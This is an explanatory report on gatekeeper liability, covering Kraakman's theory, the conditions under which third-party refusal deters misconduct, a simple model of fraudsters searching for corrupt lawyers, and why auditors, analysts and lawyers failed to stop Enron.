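# Gatekeeper liability: making third parties responsible for refusing to help with misconduct

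## What is a gatekeeper, and why punish someone who did not commit the wrong?

Gatekeeper liability holds a private party legally responsible for a wrong it did not commit but could have stopped by refusing to help. An auditor may face it after signing a client's false accounts, and a pharmacy after filling orders it had reason to suspect. Lawmakers usually aim first at the primary wrongdoer, the person or firm that commits the misconduct. They turn to the gatekeeper because the wrongdoer needs something from it, such as a signature or a supply of goods, and because a gatekeeper that fears a lawsuit may refuse to provide it.

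Legal scholars developed the theory in the 1980s, mostly with corporate fraud in mind, and returned to it after Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its debts, collapsed in 2001. A newer question is whether companies that rent out computing power, or bodies that test AI models, could act as gatekeepers for AI developers.

### Where the idea came from

The standard definition comes from the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who described gatekeeper liability in *Gatekeepers* (1986) as falling on "private parties who are able to disrupt misconduct" by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He treated it as one branch of the broader liability of people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of a wrong but might be able to prevent it. This broader subject included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and proposals of the time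 to penalise employers who hired illegal immigrants. He called such people "cops on the beat", a metaphor he credited to Jeremy Bentham.

Two 1984 articles had laid the groundwork. In one, on the mechanisms of market efficiency, Ronald Gilson and Kraakman explained what an investment bank adds when a company sells shares. Buyers cannot easily check the company's claims, and a company that seldom raises money has little reputation to lose by lying, while a bank that regularly brings companies to market has a lot to lose. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy 2001) restates the argument in terms of a bond: when the company cannot credibly pledge its own reputation, an intermediary pledges its reputation instead, and loses some of its value if the shares turn out to be bad. That value is the gatekeeper's reputational capital.

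Kraakman's other 1984 article dealt with legal strategies for corporate liability. Well-funded companies insure or reimburse their managers, so personal liability often costs a manager nothing. Kraakman (1998) later summarised the "gatekeeper strategy" in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* as blocking that reimbursement, or extending liability to outside directors and accountants, where the company's own liability was too weak a deterrent. These people were inside the company or close to it, and the 1986 article extended the idea to anyone who contracts with a wrongdoer and can hold back goods or services.

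### Whistleblowers, accomplices and employers

A whistleblower discloses misconduct, whereas a gatekeeper refuses to take part in it and may do so without telling anyone. The same person can have both roles. Alzola (2017), in *Beware of the Watchdog*, notes that American accountants have a legal duty to report clients' illegal acts to the company's board and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. An accountant can have this duty to report with or without a duty to withhold services.

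An accomplice helps on purpose, or at least knows what the help is for, while a gatekeeper may have known nothing. A gatekeeper can easily become an accomplice. In the Continental Vending case of 1969, which Alzola recounts, a court convicted three auditors of fraud for certifying an annual report that arguably complied with accounting rules but hid what a reader most needed to know. An auditor can face gatekeeper liability for much less, such as ignoring a red flag (a fact that should make a reasonable gatekeeper investigate further) without ever meaning to help.

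Employers are legally responsible for wrongs their staff commit on the job, under a doctrine called vicarious liability. If a delivery driver carelessly injures someone while working, the victim can sue the company, even if it trained the driver well. Kraakman's 1998 survey contrasts employers, who direct the work and can dismiss the worker, with gatekeepers, who can only withhold what their clients want from them.

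*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how American regulators have required large companies to police their business partners. BP must audit the operators of offshore oil platforms for environmental compliance, and American Express must monitor independent debt collectors for deceptive practices. The policing company is the customer in these cases, so its threat to withhold business carries more weight than an auditor's. A debt collector dropped by American Express loses income, while an auditor that refuses to sign may lose its client to a rival.

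### Narrow and broad definitions

Scholars have never agreed on who counts as a gatekeeper. Partnoy complained in 2001 that they were unclear about which gate was being kept and who stood on either side. In *Understanding Enron*, the Columbia law professor John Coffee (2002) used the word for "reputational intermediaries", professionals who stake their reputations to vouch for information that investors cannot easily verify. He later defined a gatekeeper as a reputational intermediary who provides verification or certification services to investors. Partnoy (2004) adopted that definition for the sake of argument in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, but noted that many other scholars used a broader one. Gilson had even suggested that the two terms might mean entirely different things. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, also deals with business transactions but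 emphasizes control, counting lawyers, bankers and accountants who can monitor and control what their clients disclose.

Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, deliberately went beyond the capital markets. In his broad sense a gatekeeper is anyone who sells a service that the wrongdoer needs, whether or not the seller vouches for the buyer. (EU competition law uses the word for something else, large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers.)

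A broader definition of gatekeeper leaves more for the law to do. Investors rely on an auditor's signature because they trust the auditor, so an auditor caught signing false accounts should lose business even if nobody sues. A pharmacy that sells to drug dealers does not vouch for its customers, and the dealers will not leave because it has been lax. Coffee's definition excludes the pharmacy, while Kraakman's and Hamdani's include it. For such a gatekeeper, legal liability has to supply most of the pressure that reputation would put on an auditor.

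### Why punishing the wrongdoer may not be enough

Gatekeepers would have little to add if fines and damages always deterred the primary wrongdoer. Economists of punishment usually start from the rule that the penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, which *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) applies to companies. If the authorities catch one offence in five, each offender they catch should pay five times the harm, so that the expected penalty equals the harm.

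Many wrongdoers cannot pay such a sum. This problem is central to the case for employer liability in Kraakman's survey, because a worker who cannot pay damages has too little reason to take care. Companies can be in the same position. Their shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and Hansmann and Kraakman observe in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that this limited liability lets companies avoid the full costs of what they do. Fining the company may also fail to deter the people who make its decisions. Jennifer Arlen and William Carney argued in 1992 that when top managers of a firm near bankruptcy lie to the market to save their jobs, holding the company liable does little to deter them and mostly moves money from one group of innocent investors to another.

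Prison can punish people who have no money, which is why Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell recommended criminal penalties for employees. But prison is expensive, a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person is guilty, and a company cannot go to prison.

A made-up case shows how these limits combine. A firm with $1 million in assets expects to gain $5 million from a fraud and has a 20% chance of being caught. If the owners have spent the proceeds by then, a court can take at most the $1 million, so the expected fine is at most 0.2 × $1 million, or $0.2 million. If the victims lose what the firm gains, the formula calls for a fine of $25 million, far more than the firm has. Better policing would not deter the fraud, because even a firm certain to lose its $1 million would come out ahead. If the court could also recover all the proceeds, the expected loss would still be only 0.2 × $6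 million, or $1.2 million, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 83% to make the fraud unprofitable.

Now suppose the fraud needs a lawyer's signature. The lawyer would earn $50,000 but lose a practice worth $2 million if the fraud came to light. At the same 20% chance, the expected loss is $400,000, eight times the fee, so the lawyer does better to refuse. The lawyer is a better target than the firm because the lawyer has more to lose and a much smaller share of the gain.

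The example depends on some generous assumptions. One is that the firm doesn't raise its offer. Anything above $400,000 would tempt the lawyer, and the firm could afford it, though a fee that size would look like a bribe to any investigator. The lawyer must also suspect fraud. If the lawyer puts the chance of fraud at 5%, the expected loss from signing falls to $20,000 and signing pays. With these figures, the lawyer refuses only when that chance is above 12.5%. Finally, no other lawyer can be willing to sign, which is one of Kraakman's conditions for the whole strategy. Coffee explains Enron by arguing that the incentives had come to favour signing, because during the 1990s the expected cost to gatekeepers of going along with managers fell while the expected benefit rose.

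### Strict liability and negligence

The lawyer in the example loses the practice whenever the fraud comes out. This is strict liability, under which defendants are liable for harm however careful they were. The main alternative is negligence, under which the lawyer is liable only for failing to take reasonable care. In securities law, the defence of having taken reasonable care is usually called due diligence.

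Under strict liability the gatekeeper decides how much checking is worthwhile. If a thorough check costs $10,000 and would expose any fraud, the lawyer will do it for a client with a 5% chance of being a fraud, because it saves an expected $20,000. For a client with a 1% chance, the expected loss is only $4,000, so the lawyer will skip the check and add $4,000 to the bill. Under negligence a court decides afterwards whether skipping the check was reasonable, so the parties must argue over what the lawyer knew and what a careful lawyer would have done. Partnoy considers avoiding that inquiry a main advantage of strict liability.

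Strict liability has its own drawbacks. An honest client gets nothing for the extra $4,000, while a client who expects $5 million from a fraud will hardly notice it, so Hamdani warns that higher prices may drive out only the law-abiding clients. Strict liability can also discourage monitoring. Arlen showed in 1994 that a company strictly liable for its employees' crimes may monitor them too little, because whatever it finds can become evidence against it. The effect should be weaker for a gatekeeper that discovers a fraud before signing, since it can avoid liability by refusing, but an auditor who finds fraud in accounts it approved last year is in much the same position as Arlen's company. A negligence rule restores the incentive to look by protecting gatekeepers who looked properly. But as Kraakman notes, a careful firm then pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to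 cut back on risky business.

### Is it fair?

Alzola objects that defenders of gatekeeper liability nearly always justify it by its results. He argues that it may be unfair whatever its results, because it makes intermediaries pay in place of the wrongdoers. He compares auditors with party hosts. By January 2013, 28 American states had laws making hosts liable for damage and injuries that their drunk guests caused to others. He also suggests that students who choose accountancy don't expect to become police officers, though he allows that perhaps they should.

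One answer is that the gatekeeper is punished for its own failure. An auditor who ignored a red flag did something wrong, and the client's fraud only determines how much damage followed. This answer works well for negligence but not for strict liability, where the auditor may have done everything right. Defenders of strict liability have to argue instead that when the fraudster is bankrupt, the loss must fall on some innocent party, and that the auditor, unlike the victims, took a fee and could have charged for the risk. That argument seems persuasive for a firm that sells assurance, but much less so for a host who was paid nothing.

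Another defence is that people who can stop a wrong with little sacrifice perhaps ought to do so, as a passer-by ought to pull a child out of a pond. Alzola considers a version of this, that gatekeepers have an obligation to frustrate bad behaviour if they can. Taken alone, this argument would also oblige the landlord and the electricity company to act, since they could often stop a fraud too. Alzola's further point, that a gatekeeper's duty depends on the wrongdoer's prior duty not to harm people, narrows the argument. The gatekeeper is a second line of defence, and in Kraakman's scheme its liability supplements the wrongdoer's rather than replacing it. A European Commission recommendation on auditors partly answers the complaint by limiting an audit firm's liability to its own contribution to the loss.

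Kraakman rejected, on practical grounds, the idea of paying gatekeepers for stopping fraud instead of punishing them for missing it, though payment might seem fairer. A court can see that a gatekeeper let a fraud through, but nobody can readily verify that a refusal prevented one, so anyone could collect a reward by claiming to have turned away a fraudster. Rewards work better when the contribution is easy to observe, as when the authorities grant immunity in return for evidence.

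Alzola's remaining argument, the one that data could settle, is about consequences. He expects liability to change which clients auditors accept, what the public expects of an audit and what auditors charge. As evidence of the first effect, he cites Daniel Goelzer, a member of the board that Congress created after Enron to oversee auditors, who reported in 2005 that some small public companies were finding it harder to engage or keep one of the four largest audit firms. This observation fits two explanations. Auditors may have been turning away lawful clients because refusing is safer than checking, which is called over-refusal, or they may have been dropping clients whose books they had good reason to distrust, which is what the liability is for.

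## What must be true for a gatekeeper strategy to work?

A threat of liability achieves little if the wrongdoer can go to someone more obliging, or if the gatekeeper cannot tell wrongdoers from honest customers. In his 1986 article Kraakman set four conditions for using the strategy, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in their original order. In paraphrase, they are:

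1. The misconduct is serious and practicable penalties do not deter it.
2. Private incentives to block it are missing or too weak.
3. Gatekeepers can and will block it reliably, whatever wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also weighed the cost to innocent third parties, meaning the friction that policing creates between a gatekeeper and everyone else it deals with.

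Later writers have used shorter lists. *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior* (Huang 2023) reduces Kraakman's conditions to efficacy, cost and incentive, and treats the failure of ordinary penalties separately, as the reason for having gatekeepers. *The Devolution of the Legal Profession* (Gilson 1990), by Kraakman's co-author, asks whether lawyers can detect the wrong, whether they will want to refuse, and whether clients will let them. None of these lists determines how severe the liability should be.

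### Misconduct that penalties do not deter

Copyright infringement has met this condition only since the arrival of the internet. Zittrain explains that large-scale copying used to take heavy investment in equipment and distribution, so a major infringer normally had to run a business. Courts could reach the business's premises, stock and takings, so the law had little need to enlist third parties. The internet then made infringement on a similar scale possible through small favours among friends and strangers. In response, Congress passed the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997, which let prosecutors charge people who shared copyrighted works without seeking a profit. But Congress did not increase enforcement funding to match, and the threat of prosecution alone did not bring infringement back down to its old level.

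The word "practicable" matters because a legislature could in theory always raise the penalty. In the economics of punishment that began with Gary Becker's work in 1968, raising fines is even the cheaper choice, since a fine costs the state almost nothing while catching more offenders means paying more police. Huang explains that this stops working because offenders run out of money, prison is expensive, and harsher penalties must be kept for worse crimes. If a $10,000 fraud already carries the heaviest sentence, a fraudster risks nothing extra by stealing $10 million. Once penalties are as high as they can usefully go, the state has to catch more offenders. Huang argues that gatekeepers can do this earlier and more cheaply than the police because they are already dealing with the offender.

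The misconduct must also be serious. For wrongs as minor as a parking offence, Zittrain suggests that lawmakers might do better to change the law to fit the behaviour, as a university might put paths where people already walk across the grass.

### Weak private incentives to refuse

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, seem to have met this condition before the 2008 financial crisis. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a study of certification markets, finds that practice differs greatly from the theory that reputational capital keeps certifiers careful. Even the most established certifiers have repeatedly been accused of self-dealing, laxity and collusion, and the study cites the rating agencies' failures in 2008 as a prominent example.

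Prodigy, an early American online service, comes closer to failing the condition, at least for some kinds of content. It presented itself as suitable for families and screened out objectionable posts before any court required it to, presumably because its subscribers wanted that. Liability could add little to that incentive and might weaken it. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy's screening made it liable, like a newspaper publisher, for a message said to defame an investment bank. Four years earlier a federal court had ruled in favor of a rival, CompuServe, which the judge believed could not screen what users uploaded. The New York court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to screen less.

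But Prodigy's own incentive extended only to messages its subscribers minded. They had no particular reason to care whether a message was unfair to an investment bank, and the bank could not punish Prodigy by cancelling a subscription. Whether a gatekeeper has an adequate incentive to stop a wrong may therefore depend on whether the victims are its own customers. Courts and legislatures have often assumed that online platforms have enough commercial reason to police bad actors. Spier and Van Loo describe this assumption as speculation in *Foundations for Platform Liability*.

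Kraakman's condition is that gatekeepers' private incentives are too weak. Huang writes instead that private gatekeepers "must already have gatekeeping incentives", arguing that the state then spends less on disciplining them. An auditor can meet both conditions, because its reputation gives it an incentive that may be real but too weak. A pharmacy that profits from suspect orders meets only Kraakman's. His condition is the better test of whether to impose liability, because a gatekeeper with strong enough incentives doesn't need it. Huang's is more useful for predicting cost, since a gatekeeper that gains by looking away will need constant supervision.

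### Routing around the gatekeeper

Liability also fails if wrongdoers can avoid the gatekeeper, which this report calls routing around. Kraakman wrote in his 1998 survey that success depends largely on "how easily would-be wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers", especially where misconduct is intentional.

Auditors come close to meeting this condition when a company first sells shares to the public, because the company needs their approval to reach investors and they see its accounts before the sale. By contrast, Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, lost in the United States Supreme Court in 2005, yet Zittrain observes that the defeat had no practical effect on the distribution or use of that kind of software. The newest file-sharing networks had no central website or service that a court could shut down, so their users did not even need to find a more tolerant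 intermediary.

Wrongdoers who need the service may look for a corrupt or careless supplier. A corrupt gatekeeper knows about the fraud and wants a share of the proceeds. To find one, the fraudster has to hint at the plan to strangers, any of whom might report it. A careless gatekeeper charges the ordinary fee and asks no questions, so the fraudster can approach it without revealing anything. Liability directly discourages carelessness by making checking cheaper than being sued, but a corrupt gatekeeper has already decided to take the risk.

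Gilson's discussion of lawyers illustrates how clients can wear down a gatekeeper that is neither corrupt nor careless. He was concerned with lawsuits that serve only to impose costs on an opponent. When employees leave a technology company to start their own, for example, the company may sue over trade secrets before it knows what the new firm will make, and the suit can scare off investors even if it is groundless. The profession's rules forbid frivolous claims. Gilson argues that clients would choose such a ban if they had to decide before knowing who would sue whom, because the suits are pure waste. Once a dispute starts, though, a client who could gain from such a suit wants an exception.

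In Gilson's account, lawyers could refuse to help with misconduct as long as clients had trouble judging legal work and found it hard to leave a firm that knew their affairs. As clients became better judges, they could take their business elsewhere, so lawyers had less power to refuse even if they were no less principled. Gilson calls this "at best a stylized history" and admits he has no reliable data that lawyers ever policed their clients in this way. Even if the history is wrong, the same problem applies to any gatekeeper whose clients can easily replace it.

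He considered three remedies. The first was to penalise lawyers more heavily, as in the 1983 amendments to Rule 11, which governs what lawyers file in American federal civil cases. The second was to discourage clients from shopping around, for example by making companies disclose more when they look for an accountant who will give a favourable opinion, so that investors would treat a change of accountants as a warning sign. The third, which he thought more speculative, was to make a company's own lawyers the gatekeepers. A company cannot easily replace its legal department for a single deal, but those lawyers depend on it for their salaries. Outsiders cannot stop a wrongdoer by refusing to help if it can do the work in-house, which matters for AI developers able to supply their own inputs. A wrongdoer may also buy the service abroad, from a supplier that the court cannot reach.

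### What it costs to find a corrupt gatekeeper

A simple model shows how much protection a mostly honest profession gives. Suppose a fraudster needs one lawyer to sign a document. A share c of lawyers is corrupt, the fraudster cannot tell which, and each approach costs s. On average, the fraudster must approach 1/c lawyers to find a corrupt one, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six, so the expected cost of the search is s/c.

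Let each approach cost $20,000 and the fraud be worth $1 million.

| Share of lawyers who are corrupt | Expected approaches | Expected search cost | Expected gain after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 2% | 50 | $1 million | nothing |
| 1% | 100 | $2 million | a loss of $1 million |

The fraud is profitable in the 5% market but not in the 1% market, though the public might call both professions honest. Each approach costs $20,000. In the 5% market it has a 5% chance of winning $1 million, so it is worth $50,000 on average. In the 1% market it is worth $10,000. Past refusals don't change these figures, so a fraudster who has been refused 30 times in the 5% market should still try again. About 8% of fraudsters who kept trying there would spend $1 million, as much as the fraud would bring in, without finding a willing gatekeeper.

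The cost of finding a corrupt lawyer rises faster as corrupt lawyers become rarer. Cutting their share from 10% to 5% adds $200,000 to the search, while cutting it from 2% to 1% adds $1 million. A crackdown that removes half of the corrupt lawyers may therefore deter few frauds if corrupt lawyers are still common afterwards, but many if they are rare. Liability can also raise s, the cost of each approach. If honest lawyers start reporting the people who approach them, each approach becomes more dangerous as well as slower.

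The model's weakest point is its assumption that the fraudster searches blindly. Someone with a recommendation from a previous client needs only one approach, at $20,000, however rare corrupt lawyers are. A fraudster who plans several frauds can also spread the search cost. Three frauds worth $1 million each would justify a $2 million search for one lawyer willing to sign all three documents. The bribe, by contrast, adds to the deterrent, since in the 5% market a fraudster who expects to pay more than $600,000 for the signature has no reason to start looking.

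Carelessness changes the result more than any of these. If 1% of lawyers are corrupt and another 9% never check, a fraudster succeeds with one lawyer in ten, and the expected cost of finding a willing one falls from $2 million to $200,000. For most frauds, then, what matters is the share of gatekeepers who will sign for any reason, so an honest but lax profession gives little protection.

Many transactions also need several gatekeepers, which *Multiple Gatekeepers* says earlier scholarship overlooked. If the fraud needs a corrupt lawyer, a corrupt auditor and a corrupt banker, and 5% of each profession is corrupt, finding all three costs $1.2 million on average and the fraud is no longer profitable. That holds only if each of them checks independently. If the lawyer and the banker rely on the audited accounts, the fraud needs only a corrupt auditor and the average search cost drops back to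 $400,000.

Finally, the share of lax gatekeepers depends on what the others do. Huang imagines two banks that both check their customers for money laundering as carefully as society would want. Either bank can reduce its own risk by checking a little harder than the other, because launderers will then prefer its rival. The rival does the same, and both end up checking more than is worthwhile, while the extra effort mainly moves launderers from one bank to the other. Huang sees the same pattern when banks withdraw from Caribbean countries rather than stay and serve a larger share of the market. When large banks turn launderers away, smaller money-service businesses may also take them on.

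### Doing without, and compulsory services

The cost of finding a corrupt lawyer deters fraud only if the fraudster needs a lawyer's signature. Suppose the fraud would bring in $1 million with a signature and $700,000 without one, because some victims insist on seeing it. The signature is then worth $300,000, which is less than the cost of finding a corrupt lawyer in either market, so the fraudster commits the fraud without it. The lawyers' refusal to sign saves the victims $300,000 but doesn't prevent the fraud.

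Legislators can keep fraudsters from bypassing the gatekeeper by making the service compulsory, for example by forbidding companies to sell shares to the public without audited accounts. A fraudster who goes ahead without the signature then commits an additional offence, which is much easier to detect because a missing document is more obvious than a false one. If compulsion makes the unsigned fraud worthless, the fraud is again profitable in the 5% market but not in the 1% market.

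Making a service compulsory also changes who buys it. Companies that choose to be audited want investors to believe the audit, so they have reason to hire a strict auditor, while companies that need an audit only to satisfy the law may prefer the cheapest auditor who asks the fewest questions. Compulsion can therefore increase demand for the careless gatekeepers that fraudsters look for, so a legislature that requires a service will usually have to control who may supply it. Compulsion also makes refusal more harmful, because honest clients whom every supplier turns away can no longer do without the service and lose access to the market.

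### Detection at a reasonable cost

An auditor can detect misconduct more easily than most gatekeepers, since it already has the client's accounts and the training to read them. Detection is harder for the operator of an online bulletin board. Zittrain points out that to block defamation, the operator would have to follow everything its users post and judge whether it is true. Reading the posts might be affordable, but finding out whether a stranger's claim about an investment bank is accurate takes an investigation.

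Kraakman, as Zittrain summarises him, distinguished two kinds of gatekeeper that differ mainly in how much they know. "Bouncers" keep known or easily recognised wrongdoers out of a market. They apply a simple test, as a shop does when it refuses alcohol to someone without proof of age. "Chaperones" have a long and close relationship with a client, watch its conduct and can influence it. Lawyers and accountants are the usual examples, because they learn their clients' business and know the rules that apply to it.

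Bouncers are cheap, so they suit markets with many customers and small transactions. Wrongdoers can learn the test, though, and someone who cannot pass it may send a friend who can. Chaperones are harder to fool and harder to replace, because a new one has to learn the client's affairs from the beginning. But they cost more, and they often depend on the client for much of their income. Huang, drawing on Coffee, notes that being close to a client lets a gatekeeper see misconduct but also gives the gatekeeper a reason to overlook it.

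Confusing chaperones with bouncers produces bad rules. Zittrain argues that defamation law treats an online service as a chaperone, though most services know almost nothing about the people who post. If services had to remove a post only after a court had found it defamatory, the law would be treating them as bouncers, but the post would stay up until then.

Gatekeepers must be able to detect misconduct cheaply, and the law must be able to make them act on what they find. American employers have a duty to confirm their workers' immigration status, but Huang's *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* describes the "chronic failure" of efforts to enlist them. The main difficulty is motivation rather than access, since employers meet their workers every day and can ask for their papers. An employer that wants cheap labour gains by not looking closely, and the state has trouble proving that it should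 have known. Huang notes the paradox that the inside knowledge that qualifies people as gatekeepers also helps them evade the state's supervision. The article proposes rewarding people who are well placed to notice violations, including victims, informants and even the targeted wrongdoers, for monitoring whether employers comply. The rewards would add to the cost of the scheme, though probably by less than inspecting every workplace would.

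A gatekeeper's refusals can harm other people. Huang gives the example of employers who reject former offenders to avoid liability for what they might do at work, which leaves the surrounding community with more people likely to reoffend. Banks that reject undocumented customers reduce their own risk but may deepen poverty where those customers live. Because gatekeepers don't bear these harms, they are likely to refuse too often, even if they can detect misconduct cheaply.

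### Questions to put to each case

- Could fines, damages or prison deter the wrongdoer without anyone else's help?
- What does the gatekeeper already lose if it helps a wrongdoer, and are the victims its own customers?
- How much worse off is the wrongdoer without the service, or with a version made in-house or bought abroad?
- What share of suppliers would provide it, through corruption or carelessness, and how easily can a wrongdoer find them?
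- If the service is compulsory, who decides which suppliers are fit to provide it?
- Does the gatekeeper apply a simple test at the door or know the client well, and does the law ask for more than it can see?
- Can a court tell when the gatekeeper looked away?
- Which lawful customers does it turn away, and who bears the cost?

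## Why did auditors, analysts and lawyers not stop Enron?

Before Enron, many judges and scholars believed that auditors would stay honest for fear of losing their reputations. Cunningham, a legal scholar writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, describes the earlier literature as relying largely on reputation as a self-enforcing device. If that were right, there would be little need for gatekeeper liability for auditors.

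### The case for relying on reputation

The best-known statement of this view is federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook's opinion in DiLeo v. Ernst & Young (1990). Investors in Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that nearly collapsed in 1984, claimed that its auditor had known about uncollectible loans and helped to hide them. Easterbrook thought this made no economic sense. "An accountant's greatest asset is its reputation for honesty," he wrote, and the firm would lose far more than two years of audit fees if people believed it covered up fraud. He recognised that the accountants on the audit might have different interests from their firm, but thought a cover-up would end even the most promising career. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit.

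Fox (2008), in *Gatekeeper Failures*, a review of Coffee's 2006 book on the professions and corporate governance, spells out the assumptions behind this reasoning. If approving a false statement costs a gatekeeper firm more in the long run than it earns in extra fees, and the firm acts rationally to maximise its own value, it will never knowingly or carelessly approve one. Since gatekeepers do fail, at least one of these assumptions must sometimes be false. Either the expected loss is smaller than Easterbrook supposed, or the people who make the decision are not pursuing the firm's interest.

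### What the gatekeepers did

Enron moved debts and failing investments into partnerships that its accounts treated as independent, although its own chief financial officer ran some of them. In October 2001 it announced a loss of about $1 billion on some of its investments. In November it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy.

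Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts for all four years. Andersen had a central standards group of experienced accountants, without close ties to clients, who reviewed difficult judgments. Fox, drawing on Coffee's book, notes that the group had lost influence by then and that the accountants working on Enron apparently did not need its approval. When one member of the group, Carl Bass, objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron matters. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They decided to keep it, noting that its fees could reach $100 million a year.

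As late as October 2001, 16 of the 17 financial analysts who covered Enron still recommended buying its shares. Many worked for investment banks that wanted Enron's business, and optimism was the norm across the industry. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, cites Coffee's figure that the ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations rose from 6:1 in 1991 to 100:1 in 2000.

Enron's lawyers had a late chance to intervene. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant at Enron, warned its chairman that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. Enron asked Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on some of the transactions she questioned, to investigate. The lawyers agreed not to second-guess Andersen's accounting, and in October they reported that they saw no need for a wider investigation. The analysts and the lawyers both relied on accounts that Andersen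 had approved, so Enron's gatekeepers provided hardly any independent checks.

Andersen did suffer the loss that Easterbrook had described. Its staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. According to Fox, Coffee believed that Andersen would eventually have failed even without the criminal charge, as more of its bad audits came to light and clients left. The penalty for a ruined reputation was therefore severe, but the risk of it did not make the auditors refuse to help Enron.

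### The firm's interest and the partner's

Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half from auditing and half from consulting and other work. This was about 0.56% of Andersen's annual worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. But Enron accounted for most of the business of David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit.

As with the lawyer in the earlier example, refusing pays when p × L is greater than f, where f is the share of income that comes from the client, L is the share of income lost if the fraud comes out, and p is the probability that it does. Suppose that Enron supplied 80% of the partner's income, that refusing would lose the client, and that the loss from refusing would last as long as the loss from exposure.

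| | Andersen | Lead partner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income from Enron | 0.56% | 80% |
| If exposure destroys the firm, refusing pays when the chance of exposure is above | 0.56% | 80% |
| If exposure costs the firm and each partner a tenth of their income, refusing pays when the chance is above | 5.6% | never |

At a 20% chance of exposure, Andersen is better off refusing whether the scandal would destroy the firm or only damage it, but the partner is better off signing in both cases. Easterbrook's arithmetic about fees is therefore correct for the firm but not for the partner.

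The partner's figures leave out prison, disgrace and the chance of finding new clients, all of which make refusing more attractive. If he could replace half of the lost income, he should refuse once the chance of ruin passed 40%, still about 70 times the firm's threshold. His threshold also depends on how the firm pays him, and most of the conflict between his interests and the firm's comes from pay based on the fees a partner brings in. If Andersen's partners had pooled their profits and shared them equally, losing Enron would have cost him 0.56%, the same as the firm, and the conflict would have disappeared.

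Professional and personal loyalties once helped restrain firms. Fox argues that accountants used to identify more with their profession and with colleagues they knew personally, but that both loyalties weakened as firms grew and pursued higher incomes, and as more staff moved between firms. Professional pride is also a public good. A firm that gives up income to uphold it bears the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit, so each firm has reason to do too little of this.

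A firm can use other controls instead. It can promote cautious people, have people outside the client relationship review judgments before anyone signs, or punish partners afterwards. Punishment can backfire because, as Arlen noted, the firm's findings may become evidence against it. Advance review avoids that problem but works only if the firm enforces it, and Andersen let the Enron team bypass it.

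Andersen made a similar mistake at WorldCom, a telecommunications company whose fraud came to light in 2002. Andersen's audit team met to consider how managers might inflate profits and correctly identified the most likely method, recording ordinary running costs as investments. According to Coffee's book, the team did not test for this, because it wanted to please WorldCom's managers and win more consulting work.

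### Why did it happen in the 1990s?

Conflicts between firms and partners existed long before Enron, so they do not explain why so many failures surfaced around 2001. In *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform*, Coffee (2004) considers two explanations.

One explanation is that gatekeepers had less to fear from the law and more to gain from agreeable clients. In Central Bank of Denver (1994), the Supreme Court held that investors could not sue people who merely aided a securities fraud. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 required investors to set out detailed facts pointing to fraudulent intent before a suit could proceed, and it generally limited defendants who had not knowingly broken the law to paying their own share of the damages. Large accounting firms also became limited liability partnerships, so partners no longer risked personal ruin over a colleague's bad audit. The SEC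 found that the largest firms' consulting revenue grew by 26% a year between 1993 and 1999, compared with 9% for auditing. Managers could not easily dismiss an auditor without alarming investors, but they could quietly cut its consulting work.

The other explanation is the stock market bubble. When share prices rise whatever the accounts show, investors stop paying attention to who has vouched for a company. Auditors then gain nothing from being strict, and managers treat the audit as a formality. Managers also had more to gain from flattering accounts, because shares and options grew from about 8% of the typical large-company chief executive's pay in 1990 to about two-thirds in 2001. Coffee argues that this led executives to inflate earnings and press gatekeepers to accept the results.

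The usual evidence for both is the number of restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. George Moriarty and Philip Livingston, in a 2001 article in *Financial Executive*, counted an average of 49 a year from 1990 to 1997, then 91 in 1998, 150 in 1999 and 156 in 2000. Companies often restate accounts that are one to three years old, so the jump in 1998 probably reflects accounts from about 1995 to 1997. Those years came just after the changes in the law, but they are also when share prices began their steepest climb, so the dates fit the bubble equally well.

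The number of restatements also depends partly on how hard people look for misstatements. In September 1998 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, began campaigning publicly against companies that manipulated their earnings, and in 1999 its staff told companies they could not dismiss a misstatement merely because it was small. Some of the rise in restatements after 1998 may therefore reflect stricter enforcement rather than worse auditing.

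The heavier liability of the 1980s did not prevent a wave of bad audits, which is a reason not to give the legal changes too much weight. In 1992, two years after Easterbrook's opinion, Ernst & Young paid $400 million to settle federal claims over its audits of failed savings banks. It had done those audits when investors could still sue over aiding and abetting and partners' personal assets were at risk.

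The bubble explanation also has a problem, because Enron's investors did care about its accounts and sold quickly once they doubted them. They seem to have assumed that any large auditor would do the job properly. If so, gatekeepers had not become irrelevant, but an auditor had just as little reason to be stricter than its rivals.

Of the legal changes, the move to limited liability partnerships probably bears most directly on the conflict inside the firm. A partner in Chicago who could lose a house over an audit in Houston had good reason to ask about it. Limited liability removed much of that reason, when partners already knew each other less well because firms were growing. Coffee's book adds that competition among the few large firms was weak, so a dissatisfied company or investor had few alternatives.

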